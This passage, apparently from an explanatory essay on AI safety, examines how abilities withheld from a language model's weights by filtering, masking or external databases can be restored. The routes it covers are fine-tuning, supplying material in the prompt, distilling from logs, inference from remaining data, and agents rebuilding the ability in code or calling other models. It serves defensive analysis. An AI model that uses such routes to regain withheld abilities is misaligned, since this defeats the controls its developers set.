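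The paper also reports that the largest model trained with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. This factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how much more computation an attacker would need to restore the ability.

### From filtered models to supplied ones

The loss-masking result is the most relevant to databases, because LMLM and Co-LMLM also let the model read the masked text. Relearning took less than a quarter as many tokens after masking as after replacement. Rathi and Radford had anticipated that reading the medical tokens might let a model develop useful internal representations of them. If so, a model trained with a database may also need less retraining to learn the facts than one that never saw them.

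Filtered models are probably close to the best case for this approach, because a model trained with a resource still reads the texts that teach the ability and learns related skills, such as how to phrase a query and use the reply. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the attacker in that test had far less text.

The comparison doesn't apply to skills that a model learned despite having a tool. The crop-and-zoom models wouldn't need retraining, because they already had the skill.

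Successful withholding gives a stronger guarantee for isolated facts. If using a database during training kept someone's birth date out of the weights, an attacker would have to know the date already to train it back in, and so wouldn't need the model to learn it.

### Supplying the missing material in context

An attacker may not need to retrain the model if the missing material fits in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, asking for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included the abstract, as they would if a search tool supplied it.

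This shows that filtering had not damaged the models' ability to read about the subject. But each abstract contained the answer, so the test required little more than reading. Using an unfamiliar idea is harder. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models had trouble using new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their internal values represented those meanings. The strongest reasoning models tested could not use new patterns reliably either. A prompt can therefore supply a missing fact more easily than an unfamiliar skill.

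Filtered models also trained with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A developer who keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning can prevent this combined attack, and can also check prompts for dangerous documents.

A model trained with an outside resource is especially easy to restore this way, because it has already learned to use that kind of resource. Someone with an LMLM's weights could build a new database from a public encyclopedia and restore the facts without training the model. Co-LMLM's database depends on the model's internal values, but someone with the weights could produce these by running the model over annotated text.

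The restriction therefore depends on who can access the resource or an equivalent. Access control can work for a company's private records if they exist only in its own database.

### When logs become training data

Access control must also cover the resource's past outputs. A system's log may contain the user's question, the model's query, the resource's reply and the final answer. Training a later model to reproduce the replies (distillation) can put the withheld ability into that model's weights.

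Masking the replies largely prevents this, as long as they stay in the input. Deleting them while keeping the answers would be a mistake, because the model would then have to answer from the question alone, and the full training signal would push it to memorise the fact. The same would happen if anyone collected the system's answers and trained another model on them.

How much a model can learn from a log depends on the withheld ability. A thousand short database replies could teach it roughly a thousand facts, but no unrelated ones. The same number of worked solutions can teach it a method for solving new problems, much as tool outputs did for Cui and colleagues' vision model.

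Developers should therefore give logs the same access restrictions as the resource. Before training on them, they should either keep each reply in the input and mask it, or remove both the reply and every answer that depends on it.

### Inference from what remains

A model may still be able to work out a fact after every explicit statement of it is removed from the training data. Small fragments can also teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in the English documents it was trained on.

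In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn something that no single training example revealed. They gave code names to five well-known cities, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city, which gave distances and directions between the hidden city and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures.

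One exact distance places the hidden city on a circle around a known city. A second distance usually leaves two possible locations, and a third can rule one out. If the distances are noisy, the model needs more examples to locate the city. None of the training examples named the hidden city or asked the model to identify it.

When asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning. They could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When choosing between a typical food from the city and foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on this task and the three others given to both models.

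Results on other tasks were weaker. After training on a hidden function's inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could define many simple functions, such as adding 14, but struggled with those that both multiply and add. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, it identified the pair better than chance but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because that would require much more complex reasoning.

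Wang, Engels and colleagues repeated two of these tasks with a newer model, Gemma 3 12B, in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). When they trained adapters on all its layers, the model almost completely failed to identify the hidden cities and functions. An adapter on a single layer worked well for a function and had some success with cities. They think training fewer weights probably made the model less likely to learn the examples without learning the pattern behind them, which is called overfitting.

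Wang and colleagues also found that a single-layer adapter changed the model's internal values in almost the same direction whatever the text. They could also teach the model what the code name stood for by training a fixed vector directly and adding it only where the name appeared. They suggest that the model already had an internal representation of the city, and that training steered the code name towards it.

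This explanation makes the hidden-city result less worrying for developers who withhold facts. GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris, and only the connection to "City 50337" was missing. If a fact never entered the weights, the model has no representation of it to use. The explanation may not cover every case, since GPT-3.5 also learned functions such as x + 883, which it is unlikely to have represented as a single familiar concept. However, it could have combined what it had already learned about addition and numbers.

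The source of the remaining evidence may also matter. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites research in which models absorbed more information from sources that other training examples had shown to be reliable. A model might therefore learn more from a few hints in reliable documents than from the same number in unreliable ones.

The filtered models are a more realistic case, because their pretraining data still included general science and whatever the filters missed. O'Brien and colleagues' models scored at chance on the version of the test that hid the alternative answers. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored close to chance on two tests based on medical exams. In models of these sizes, the remaining data did not restore much of the withheld knowledge.

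Larger models may infer more, as the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that a filter misses. Developers can reduce the risk of inference by withholding related facts together and testing whether the model can work out any of them from the rest.

### Rebuilding the ability

An agent that can write and run code may recreate an ability without learning it. A model trained to use a calculator may be unable to multiply long numbers itself, but it can get the answer with one line of Python.

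Chess requires a longer program, though the basic search rule is short:

V(p) = max_m [−V(p_m)]

Here V(p) is the value of position p for the player about to move, and p_m is the position after move m. The minus sign is needed because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The program looks ahead a fixed number of moves, estimates the value of each final position by counting pieces, and works backwards to choose a move. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

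Such a program would play far worse than Stockfish, but it would let the agent look ahead. So even if the developer had kept this ability out of the weights completely, the agent could still plan its chess moves. The same approach would not recover a fact such as Napoleon's birth date, which can't be calculated from general principles, so the agent would have to find a record of it.

An agent can rebuild a withheld ability most easily when it knows a suitable method and can check the results. It can test a chess program by having it play games, but an agent with only a computer cannot confirm that a laboratory technique works. Restricting code execution, internet access and running time makes rebuilding harder, but also makes the agent less useful for legitimate work.

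An ability can be absent from the model's weights but present in the whole system. To test for this, the developer should disconnect the resource that supplied the ability, leave the agent its other tools, and give it plenty of time to attempt tasks that require the ability. If the agent completes a task by writing its own program, that should count as a success. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model or its tools improve.

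Other AI models are also part of the system if the agent can reach them. An agent with internet access might get the withheld ability by downloading or calling another model instead of writing a replacement. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

If an agent rebuilds a search procedure in code instead of learning it in its weights, people can read the program. That could help with the 2019 concern about hidden search, provided that someone monitors the programs the agent writes and runs. A readable program gives no protection against a person who wants the agent to do the task.

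### What access each route requires

Inference and rebuilding need neither the weights nor a prompt that contains the missing material, so both may become easier as models improve.

| Route | Access to the weights | Missing material in the context | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes, or a fine-tuning service | No | Examples of the ability and computing power |
| Supply in context | No | Yes | The original resource or an equivalent |
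| Training on logged outputs | Yes, though another model's weights will do | No | Enough recorded answers |
| Inference from what remains | No | No | A capable model and enough related evidence |
| Rebuilding | No | No | A capable agent that can run code, and a method it knows or can find |
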